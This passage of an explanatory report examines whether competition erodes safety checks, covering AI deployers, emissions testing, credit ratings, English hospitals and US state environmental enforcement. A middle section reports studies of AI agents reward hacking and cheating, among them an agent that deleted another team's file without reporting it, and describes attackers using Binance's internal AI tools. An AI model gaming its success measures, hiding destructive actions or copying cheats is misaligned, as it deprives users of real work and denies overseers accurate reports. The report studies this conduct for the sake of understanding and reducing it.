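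Choi and colleagues find the same order when the correlation is imperfect. As the risk rises, the market moves from a regime where firms can race to the bottom, to one where too few may enter, to one with no distortion. Whether a distortion occurs in the first two regimes also depends on the correlation and the quality of the tests. For *k* = 0.8, the first boundary is at a risk of about 62% and the second at about 73%. A stronger first-mover advantage raises the first boundary, from 52% at *k* = 0.55 to 64% at *k* = 0.9. These boundaries assume that firms settle on the more profitable outcome when two are possible, which rules out races driven by fear of missing out. Below a risk of 50%, early deployment is profitable even in the first period alone, so the firms would deploy with or without competition.

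"Too little entry" means less entry than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, society does best if neither firm deploys in the first period. In the third row, waiting cuts the chance that an unsafe technology reaches the market from 63% to 28%. Two firms that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would have deployed immediately, so competition makes them more cautious in this case.

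### How far the model fits deployers

Deployers that buy the same model run highly correlated risks, because a flaw in it affects them all. In Choi and colleagues' model, this correlation can strengthen either distortion, racing or waiting. When the first-mover advantage is large, correlation makes a race more likely. If the early firm's technology is safe, its rival's probably is too. The early firm can therefore expect a competitor in the second period, so it gains more from a head start. When the advantage is small, correlation generally makes firms more willing to wait, because a rival's experience is a better guide to their own risk.

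The outcome for deployers thus depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. With a risk of 58% and a test that detects 90% of unsafe systems, both firms are certain to deploy early only if an early deployer keeps more than about 75% of the market. Between 69% and 75%, both may still deploy early if each fears that the other will. Below 69%, both wait. For example, if an early deployer keeps only 55%, a firm whose rival deploys early earns 0.189 by waiting and 0.130 by deploying early too.

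Few deployers are likely to keep three-quarters of a market just because they adopted AI first. Choi and colleagues trace the advantage to several sources, including user data that improves the product, AI that helps to build the next AI, and the cost of switching supplier. Insurers don't build models, so the second source hardly applies to them. The others vary by industry. A traveller can choose a new insurer for every trip, whereas a company that has built its payroll around one bank's software may stay with that bank for years. Competition should therefore cause more premature adoption in business banking than in travel insurance.

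When the advantage of deploying early is small, the model also allows a useful division of labour, in which one firm deploys and the other waits to learn from the result. If the risk is 55%, a test detects 75% of unsafe systems and the early deployer keeps 55% of the market, the early firm earns 0.148, the waiting firm earns 0.203, and neither gains by switching. The early firm serves the entire market in the first period, so its experiment exposes everybody. An insurer with 2% of the market would expose only its own policyholders, and other insurers could learn from the result.

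The model also assumes, less plausibly, that both firms learn after one period whether the early technology was safe. Deployers often get no such clear signal, because errors may take years to appear and an insurer may never publish them. A rival that hears of no problems may conclude that the system is safe and adopt it too.

In the model, firms can also withdraw an unsafe technology without further harm. A deployer that has dismissed the people who used to do the work can't withdraw so easily. That ought to make it more cautious about adopting, since discovering a fault is less useful to a firm that can't act on it. But a firm that overestimates how easily it can withdraw will adopt too early.

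In the basic version of the model, firms share a market without undercutting each other. When Choi and colleagues also let competition reduce profits, ordinary races to the bottom occur under a wider range of conditions within the racing regime they examine. Deployers that compete mainly on price are closer to this second version.

The most important difference is that the model covers only the timing of deployment. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out how much firms invest in safety. Two insurers might both wait a year for a rival to find the faults in a claims agent, then adopt it and dismiss their reviewers. Waiting would spare their customers the early faults but would not preserve oversight afterwards.

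### Safeguards built into the model

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, stay within its permissions and report honestly on its own work. Every deployer that buys the model benefits, including those under the most pressure to cut costs. A deployer such as an insurer can quickly dismiss its human reviewers, but it usually has neither the skill nor a reason to train the model to be less honest. On this view, the care taken by a few developers matters more than competition among thousands of deployers.

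In the insurance example, if a developer releases a better model that halves the agent's error rate from 2% to 1%, the average harm from an unreviewed claim falls from $20 to $10. Every insurer that wasn't checking claims becomes safer without doing anything itself.

But the same improvement can make a careful insurer's claims less safe. At a 2% error rate, the harm that remains after review is $4 a claim. At 1%, an insurer that bears a quarter of the harm no longer saves enough from the review to cover its cost, so it drops the review and the harm rises to $10. Society saves the $3 cost of the review but suffers $6 of extra harm. The developer would have to cut the error rate to 0.4% to make unreviewed claims as safe as reviewed ones were before. This can happen without competition, though faster rivals would lead the insurer to drop the review sooner.

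Deployers also choose which model to buy, and models differ widely in how they behave. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that measures reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it games the measure of success instead of doing the job properly. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

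Gray Swan has run 20 models through this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, so a deployer can't rely on the developer's name alone. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

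If developers can offer well-behaved models at a low price, deployers can save money without giving up the safeguard of good conduct. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper alternative to Astra, cheated in only 1.1% of test runs. Other test results give some support to the worry that competition can lower safety by pushing deployers towards cheap models that cheat more, even though no deployer alters a model. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers, and deployers can often run such models at low cost.

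A model's conduct also depends on how the deployer sets it up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

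Vaid also found that the habit carried over to new problems. With no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had previously seen a cheating submission accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A deployer decides whether its agents can see each other's work and what happens to rejected submissions, so two companies can get very different conduct from the same model.

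Instructions also affect how models behave. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Deployers have considerable room to make a model's behaviour better or worse after the developer has trained it.

A deployer's set-up can also fail when the model isn't the cause. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's account in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the hackers used a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process, and Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its digital wallets. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from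 its own AI tools, expert says* said the theft exposed failures in the security of workplace AI.

A developer can make a model harder to manipulate, but the deployer decides which systems an internal tool can reach and who can give it instructions. The repairs Binance made after the theft were within its own control. It rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

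The theft also casts doubt on the idea that a deployer will protect itself if enough of its own money is at stake. Binance said 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by 31 October, which suggests the exchange, rather than its customers, bore most of the loss. The exchange had a strong financial reason to secure its tools and still left them vulnerable. Competition need not have played any part, since a monopoly exchange with the same tools and permissions would have been open to the same attack.

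## Whether competing firms cut safeguards: evidence from other trades

Competition protects a check only if customers reward the firms that carry it out. Economists have measured what customers reward in older trades by comparing firms that have many rivals with firms that have few. The best evidence comes from car emissions testing, credit rating and hospital care.

### Car owners who want to pass

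New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to do them. It fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The car's owner chooses the station and pays, but most of the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that a station's pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to a little over 1% fewer failures per extra rival. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

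Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons to rule out the possibility that cars in busy areas were in better condition or that mechanics there were more skilled. One comparison looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

A difference in the test's rules for older and newer cars provides better evidence. A car's computer stores fault codes, and a mechanic can erase them just before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the computer has rechecked the car. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars could have only one unset, so erasing the codes just before the test was less likely to work on them. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about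 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. Skilled mechanics or well-kept cars would not explain a break exactly between model years 2000 and 2001.

The stations had a clear financial motive for leniency. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and those who left took their repair business with them. Suppose a customer spends $2,200 a year on repairs and half of that is profit. If an honest fail lowers the chance of keeping the customer by five percentage points, it costs the station an average of $55 in profit, twice the higher of the two test fees. Stations in their first year, which had few regular customers, responded most to competition. Their pass rates rose by about 0.29 points per rival, compared with 0.07 at older stations. Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to switch, and competition did not make stations more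 lenient with them.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. Nearby rivals also account for only part of the cheating. The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of the nearly 2 million tests that cars did fail. The true effect of competition is probably larger, since owners will drive more than 0.2 miles to get a pass. But earlier studies of an older tailpipe exhaust test suggested that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

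Inspectors can also defeat a stricter rule. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions standard. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect, which legitimate repairs cannot explain. This is evidence of how much discretion testers have, but not of how competition affects their use of it.

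Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra used roadside sensor readings from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012 to try to separate the effects of competition and strict rules on misconduct by carmakers. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017), they estimated that fiercer competition made misconduct more likely, but that tighter standards had almost twice the effect, with each 1% of tightening raising the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. These estimates rely on a model of carmakers' choices, so they are less direct evidence than the New York results. Chopra concluded that tightening a standard is pointless without better monitoring. A rule that a person must review every insurance claim could fail in the same way if inspectors checked only the log of approvals.

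### Companies that pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds by how likely they are to repay. Investors and regulators rely on the grades, but the company that issues the bonds pays the agency's fee. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

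*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the ratings that Fitch's older rivals gave in industries where Fitch's market share grew faster or slower. It covers about 19,600 yearly ratings of firms from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation higher, or about 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of moving one firm in five up one step, for example from A− to A. The figure fell to about one in nine when the study compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its accounts.

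The grades also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms with a speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with the safer investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

A rating agency that pleases a borrower earns money now, while an inflated rating damages its reputation only when the borrower defaults. That may take a long time, since agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduces the future profits from a good reputation, and so gives agencies less reason to protect it. Long delays make careless checking less risky for a rating agency, in addition to making checking more expensive, as in Catalini and colleagues' model.

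Other economists dispute the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) uses the same measure of competition but finds no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for such differences, so the dispute is about whether their adjustments were adequate. It bears more directly on whether ratings rose than on whether they became worse at predicting default. Evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another rival, did.

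Competition has had better effects on some similar work. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it improved the work of analysts who forecast companies' results for investors. The investors who use the forecasts indirectly pay these analysts, and a short-term forecast soon turns out right or wrong. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency challenged a monopolist. They suggest that reputation works best when there is some competition but not too much.

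### English hospitals under two sets of rules

The government introduced competition into English hospital care twice, on different terms, which allows an unusual comparison. The National Health Service is funded by taxes and treats patients free of charge. From 1991, local health authorities bought care for their residents and bargained with hospitals over price, but they had little information about the quality of treatment. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down and, after 1997, discouraged it.

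Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used these changes to compare hospitals with more competitors to those with fewer. Death rates from heart attacks were higher where there was more competition. In an earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the benefit of advances in treatment. Hospital Healthcare, reporting on the research, put that benefit at 7%.

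Meanwhile, waiting times fell. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had improved the aspects of care that buyers could see at the expense of those nobody was measuring. They acknowledged in the earlier version that overall quality might still have risen. Heart attack patients go to an emergency department without comparing hospitals, so hospitals may have moved resources from emergency care to treatments for which they could win business.

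Competition returned in 2006 with different rules. Patients who needed planned treatment could choose between at least four hospitals, with help from their family doctor. They could compare waiting times and, from 2007, published information on quality. The government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals had to compete for patients on things like quality and waiting times.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003, before the reform, and in 2007, after it. It measured market concentration, which is highest when one hospital treats everybody. As a result of the reform, the heart attack death rate was 2.46% lower in a market that was 10% less concentrated, a difference of about a third of a percentage point from the average rate of 13.2%. Death rates had been higher in the more competitive areas before the reform and were lower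 there afterwards. The same comparison between 2001 and 2003, when there was no reform, showed no such shift.

The study found no increase in spending. The version published in 2013 found that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Patients had also begun moving to hospitals with better survival records.

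Later research makes the improvement look smaller and less general. Black (2014), in *How useful is competition in improving hospital performance?*, objected that the routine hospital records used in the heart attack studies may not identify heart attacks reliably or fully account for how ill the patients were. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed 288,279 heart attack patients over nine years and distinguished between types of heart attack. They still estimated that the reform lowered heart attack deaths, but the effect was not statistically significant. For hip fractures, they found that it cut the death rate by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5%, though the confidence interval came close to including zero.

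Emergency patients are an odd group for testing the effects of competition, because hospitals don't compete for them. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, examined planned operations instead, and their results point the other way. At a hospital with the average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacement, from a base of 5.72%, and by 0.30 points after knee replacement, from a base of 1.9%. They found no effect for heart bypass surgery. Waiting times for hip and knee replacements also rose more where hospitals had more rivals.

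Their study did find fewer deaths among emergency patients with heart attacks and hip fractures, so surgeons may have shifted effort from planned to urgent work. Yan Feng and colleagues found that competition made no significant difference to how patients at 337 hospitals rated their own health after hip replacement. Black, who co-edited the journal that published Feng's study, thought an effect should have been easiest to find in planned surgery.

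Less competition can also harm patients. Whitehouse and Schiraldi, in a working paper for the UK's competition authority, studied falls, pressure ulcers, blood clots and urinary infections among hospital patients. They found that mergers in areas with few hospitals could significantly increase such harm unless they also improved care. The evidence against price competition in the 1990s is firmer than the evidence for any general benefit from the 2006 reform.

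### Why fixed prices had opposite effects

Where prices were fixed, there was cheating in emissions testing, but hospitals gave better care to at least some patients. The results differed mostly because the people choosing the firms wanted different things.

| Trade | Who chooses or pays | What they want | What they can see | Who suffers from poor work | With more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
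| Emissions testing | Car owner | A pass | The result | The public | More lenient tests |
| Credit rating | Company that issues the bonds | A high grade | The grade | Investors | Higher and less informative grades (disputed) |
| Hospitals, 1990s | Local health authority | Low prices and short waits | Prices and waits, but little about quality | Patients | Shorter waits, more heart attack deaths |
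| Hospitals after 2006 | Patient, with a doctor's advice | Good and prompt treatment | Waits and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer emergency deaths (partly disputed), worse hip and knee surgery |

If firms can't cut prices, they compete harder on whatever else attracts customers. This gives hospitals a reason to treat patients better, since patients want to recover, but it gives emissions-testing stations a reason to cheat, since car owners want their cars to pass. Honest emissions tests protect the public, and car owners would often be happy to do without them.

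The level of the fixed price also matters, because a firm wants extra customers only if they bring in a profit. Suppose a hospital receives £6,000 for an operation that costs it £5,000, and performs 400 a year. Better aftercare would cost £100 per patient and attract 100 more patients, raising the hospital's surplus from £400,000 to £450,000. If the operation cost £6,200 instead, the same improvement would increase the hospital's loss from £80,000 to £150,000. Rough calculations by Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani suggest that hospitals lost more on hip and knee replacements than on heart bypasses, which would explain why only the hip and knee replacements got worse. Emissions stations are different because they earn most of their money from later repairs. Bennett and colleagues found no clear difference in how stations responded to rivals on either side of the line between the $27 and $11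 zones.

This evidence does not establish that competition on price lowers quality and fixed prices raise it. Within a few years, the 2006 reform fixed prices, published more information and gave patients a choice, so comparing the two English episodes cannot isolate which change mattered most. In an American study that Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues review, more competition for patients in private managed-care plans, which negotiate their prices, was associated with fewer deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. More competition for patients in Medicare, the federal scheme for older people, was associated with more deaths, even though Medicare fixes its prices. A likely reason is that Medicare paid the hospitals too little for these patients.

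### Which AI deployers resemble these trades

Emissions testing is a good guide to deployers whose customers would prefer a weaker check. For example, a company might use AI to verify the ages of visitors to gambling sites. The sites pay for the service and lose money whenever it turns somebody away, while a wrong approval harms a child. If the company has people examine doubtful cases, it will reject more visitors and may lose contracts to a more lenient competitor. Setting a fixed price for age checks would not help, because the sites would still prefer the lenient service.

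Credit rating resembles AI auditing more closely. A deployer can hire an auditor to reassure its clients, but the deployer pays the auditor and can choose a different one next time. If the system's errors take years to appear, the auditor risks little by being lenient. A client can avoid this conflict of interest by running its own test with planted errors.

Most insurers that automate claims are more like English hospitals in the 1990s, because policyholders can compare premiums and speed but not how often each insurer wrongly refuses a claim. Unlike car owners who need a pass, however, few policyholders object to the check itself. They object to the delay and the cost, so an insurer that could review claims quickly and cheaply would be less likely to lose customers to its rivals.

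The fixed-price studies leave out price competition, which most deployers face. An emissions station in New York could not lower its fee, so it could not undercut a competitor by skipping work. An insurer that dismisses its claims reviewers can pass some of the saving on to customers. Stations that cheated also risked penalties. New York made nearly 7,000 audits of its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, and the cheating still continued. An insurer that halves its team of reviewers may not be breaking any rule. For both reasons, the emissions results could understate how strongly rivals affect a deployer's checks.

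The hospital research applies most directly to hospitals that use AI, for example to read scans. Hospitals that compete at fixed prices have a reason to protect any check whose results patients can see. But if the software misses a small tumour and no radiologist looks at the scan, the error may not affect the hospital's published figures for years, whereas a shorter wait for results appears in them almost at once.

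## Whether governments relax environmental rules to compete

Unlike New York's garages and England's hospitals, which competed under rules they could not change, governments set their own rules and may loosen them to attract business from one another. Researchers have tested this idea in environmental law for decades, particularly in the United States, where the states compete for the same factories. Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, recalls that it was a powerful argument for national environmental laws in the early 1970s. Debris on a Cleveland river had caught fire in 1969, and an oil blowout had fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara. Many people took both as signs that states would always cut corners on pollution to win business.

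### Two conditions for a race

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, argue that a regulatory race can occur only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They reviewed research on labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

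Much more often, political pressure at home leads governments to adopt different rules. The result resembles what economists call Tiebout sorting, in which places offer different mixes of taxes, services and rules, and people settle where the mix suits them. When rules do become more alike, it is usually because governments have agreed to harmonise them or have copied each other.

Environmental rules are often a weak reason to move a factory. Controlling pollution usually costs little compared with a firm's other expenses, and a company that has sunk a lot of money into a plant can't credibly threaten to abandon it. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2007) notes that early studies found little evidence that firms chose locations based on environmental rules. Later studies found that investment does respond to them, so the first condition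 holds at least in part.

The second condition depends on what officials believe about firms, and those beliefs may be wrong. In Konisky's survey of senior officials in state environmental agencies, reported in *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, almost half thought enforcement was an important factor in where companies put new facilities. The answers also indicate that competing states' decisions influence the agencies. A state whose officials overestimate how easily firms move may loosen its rules to keep a factory that would have stayed anyway, leaving its residents with dirtier air and no extra jobs.

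Politicians can also lose votes by loosening environmental rules. In American surveys between 1996 and 2000, people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (regulation should be much tougher) to 7 (regulation is already too heavy). The average answer was 3.23, slightly on the side of tougher rules.

AI deployers vary in how easily they can move. A hospital has to treat patients near where they live, so it can't escape a rule on AI by relocating. An insurer can't leave its policyholders behind either, but it may be able to process their claims abroad.

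### Whether laxer rules leave people worse off

Even if states loosen their rules to attract firms, it doesn't follow that they should stop. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) objects that the phrase "race to the bottom" confuses whether competition makes rules laxer with whether people are worse off as a result.

The traditional fear is that states face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two insurers that both dropped claims review. In Swire's illustration, two identical states start with environmental standards of seven on a ten-point scale, the best level for their residents, and both lower them to four to attract factories. They then have the same number of factories as before and more pollution.

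Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, thinks this argument is flawed. In his view, a state in effect sells firms the right to locate there, and firms accept its taxes and rules in return. He asks why competition among states should harm society if competition among sellers of ordinary goods benefits it.

Revesz relies on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, capital moves freely to wherever it earns the most after tax, while workers stay where they are. More capital raises wages by making workers more productive. Each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on emissions. Oates and Schwab show that competing states will tax capital only enough to cover the public services it uses, because a higher tax would cost residents more in lost wages than it raised. The states then tighten the emissions limit until a little more clean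 air would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them. Each state's residents bear all the costs and get all the benefits of its limit, so this limit is also the best for the country.

The result changes if the tax is higher. Suppose a looser limit would raise wages in a state by $10 million and cause its residents $12 million of harm. The state would keep its current limit. But if the firms it attracted would also pay $3 million more in tax than their public services cost, the state would gain $13 million and loosen the limit. Another state would otherwise have collected that $3 million, so the country would gain only the $10 million in wages and be $2 million worse off. The $3 million is like the profit that a faster insurer takes from a slower one.

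Competition can also make rules too strict. A looser limit that raised wages by $10 million and did $8 million of harm would leave the country $2 million better off. But a state that had to subsidise the new firms by $3 million would lose $1 million overall, so it would reject the looser limit. Revesz sees no general reason to expect competition to make rules too lax. He adds that states barred from competing on pollution could compete on something else, such as worker safety. A federal minimum standard for one kind of rule might therefore just move the problem to another kind.

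Swire accepts that the model is logically sound but rejects its assumptions. The model assumes that officials know exactly how a rule will affect jobs, wages and pollution, and how much their citizens value each. It also assumes that no pollution crosses state borders and that officials do whatever their citizens want. In practice, industry has more influence than the people who breathe the air. Suppose a rule would cost one company $5 million and be worth $10 to each of a million residents. The rule is worth having, but the company has good reason to spend heavily on fighting it, while no single resident has reason to spend more than $10 defending it.

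There is good evidence that states neglect harm that crosses their borders. *Transboundary pollution and the selective enforcement of environmental policy* (2013) reports that facilities closer to state borders violated the federal Clean Air Act more often, as one would expect if states were lenient with polluters whose smoke drifts into the next state. *Downwind and out* (2021), a study of power plants, presents evidence that the siting of major polluters helps keep pollution away from the home county or state.

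But states could behave this way without competing for business. Revesz points out that a state would have the same reason to let its smoke drift across the border even if no firm could ever move. A powerful industry could also get lax rules from a state it could not leave. Swire's objections are therefore a strong argument against leaving pollution entirely to the states, but only part of that argument is about competition. Competition gives companies one more way to put pressure on officials, because they can threaten to move.

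### Testing for a race among the American states

Under most federal environmental laws, the national government sets standards, and states can apply for the authority to enforce them. In *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies*, Chang, Sigman and Traub (2007) note that some observers fear states use this authority to adopt laxer policies. Their model suggests that the arrangement could instead allow stricter rules than would otherwise be feasible.

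States carried out 96% of inspections and 88% of punitive actions under the Clean Water Act in 2003, according to Konisky. He quotes the economist Hilary Sigman's view that authorised states have "quite a free hand to conduct (or ignore) the program".

If states compete by relaxing enforcement, each should respond to what its rivals do. But a response alone isn't evidence of a race to the bottom, because states might tighten enforcement together as well as relax it together. A race to the bottom requires an asymmetric response, in which a state relaxes enforcement when its rivals are laxer but doesn't tighten it when they are stricter.

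Suppose one state inspects 60% of its polluting facilities each year and its rival inspects 40%. If each state closes half the gap in a year, they meet at 50% and the average doesn't change. If only the stricter state responds, its rate drops to 50%, then 45%, and ends up close to 40%. When states respond only to laxer rivals, a temporary cut can also become permanent. If one state reduces inspections during a recession, the others follow, and the first state would then be stricter than its rivals if it restored its old rate.

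In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. The basic model, which he sets out in his companion paper on the susceptibility of states, is

*E* = *δR* + *βX* + *s* + *y* + *ε*.

*E* is a state's enforcement in a given year, and *R* is a weighted average of enforcement in the states it competes with. *X* covers other influences, such as unemployment and the governor's party. The term *s* accounts for lasting differences between states, *y* accounts for events that affect every state in the same year, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. If *δ* is above zero, states respond to their competitors.

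Konisky measured enforcement by the number of inspections per regulated facility and the number of actions against violators per facility. In the companion paper, a state's competitors are the other states in its economic region, with more weight given to those with more people. Each state may influence the others, so a simple correlation could mislead. To address this, Konisky used competitors' income, population, density and urbanisation to predict their enforcement, then tested whether the state responded to the predicted part.

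Konisky found clear evidence that states respond to each other, but not in the asymmetric way that a race to the bottom requires, because they also followed rivals when doing so would presumably make them less attractive to business. In his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, he reports that some states weakened enforcement in response to competition and others strengthened it.

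Earlier studies had also disagreed. Konisky describes work by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution. They found that states responded to changes in states that had started out stricter, but not to changes in laxer ones, which looks more like a race to the top. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found the opposite in surface mining regulation. States responded to their competitors' enforcement when their own was stricter, but showed no significant response when their own was laxer.

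One possible explanation for these mixed results was that only economically weak states relax their rules to compete. A state with few jobs has more to gain from a new factory and should be more responsive to a company's threat to leave. But the companion paper offers only modest evidence that states with smaller economies respond more to rivals. In some cases, only the states that should in theory face the least pressure responded. Konisky (2009) tested the explanation again in *Assessing U.S. State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, using an index of economic vulnerability based on growth, unemployment and manufacturing, and found little evidence that more vulnerable states were more likely to respond to rivals.

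Konisky and Woods then returned to the question together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (2026), which examined how states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. This time they found robust evidence of the asymmetric response in both areas. In mining, the response was stronger during Republican presidencies.

The mining result confirms what Woods found 20 years earlier. The result for air pollution is more surprising, because Konisky's 2007 study also covered air. The new study covers more than twice as many years, which makes it easier to tell an asymmetric response from a symmetric one. States may also have behaved differently after 2000. The new study leaves out water and hazardous waste, so it doesn't overturn the earlier findings on those.

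Woods and Konisky had also used different methods in their separate work. Woods measured the gap between a state's enforcement and its competitors', and asked whether states above and below their competitors behaved differently. Konisky first asked whether a state's enforcement moved with its competitors'. Woods's method is the more direct test for asymmetry.

Party politics could explain some of the similarity between states. In *Controlling the Regulators*, Bergquist compared states under Republican and Democratic control between 2000 and 2017 and found that governors and legislatures influence how their agencies enforce clean-air rules. If several neighbouring states elect governors who dislike environmental regulation, enforcement could weaken in all of them without any competition. But shared politics should lead states to tighten enforcement together as well, so it doesn't easily explain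 why they would follow laxer rivals and ignore stricter ones.

The effect of Republican presidencies fits the idea that states compete more when the federal government supervises them less closely. Arik Levinson had tested a similar idea for the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy, and found no convincing evidence that competition increased.

States can compete for coal production even if no existing business relocates, because a power station can buy its coal elsewhere and a mining company with sites in several states can choose where to expand. Evidence of races in mining and air pollution is compatible with Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that races are rare, because these are only two areas of regulation. An asymmetric response doesn't show how far enforcement fell or how much extra pollution resulted.

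### Weak enforcement behind an unchanged rule

Most of the evidence for a race concerns enforcement rather than the written rules. A state that wants to run a federal programme itself can't set a standard below the federal one, but it can carry out fewer inspections. Changing a law takes a public vote, whereas cutting inspections may need only a smaller budget.

Weakening a pollution rule and enforcing it less can save a polluter the same amount of money. Suppose obeying a pollution limit costs a company $30,000 a year, and the fine for breaking it is $100,000. If inspectors catch half of all violators each year, the expected fine is $50,000 and the company obeys. If they catch only a tenth, the expected fine is $10,000 and polluting is cheaper, although the limit hasn't changed.

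Weak enforcement is also hard to measure. A state may take fewer actions against violators because it has become more lenient or because its companies break the law less often. Konisky's count of actions gives a warning letter the same weight as a fine, so a state that replaced fines with letters would look just as strict. Counts of inspections avoid both problems, but they don't show how thorough each inspection was.

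Some states have also competed through written law, by forbidding their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *Minimal Stringency* (McElfish, 1995) reports that nearly half the states, mostly in the South and the mountain West, had such restrictions by 1995. McElfish took this as a strong sign that many states would regulate less than the federal government if they could.

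In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (2021), Woods studied when states adopted these "No More Stringent" laws and how broad the laws were. The study found two signs that economic competition, and not only voters' preferences, influenced the laws. States responded to the policies of their immediate neighbours and to costs in a wider group of economic peers. In *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026), Woods also found that the cost of complying with environmental rules was significantly lower in states with broader and more restrictive laws.

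States are still adopting such limits. Wooten (2026) reports in *AEMC adopts water rules to comply with new environmental regulation* that Alabama's regulators changed their water-quality rules in October 2026 to comply with a new state law, which restricts environmental standards and relies by default on federal assessments of toxicity. *In a Years-Long Fight, the Illinois Environmental Justice Movement Gets a Win* (Gopal, 2026) describes a move in the other direction, a bill to strengthen Illinois's enforcement of emission limits in heavily polluted communities. These choices look more like the variety that Carruthers and Lamoreaux describe than a general race to relax rules.

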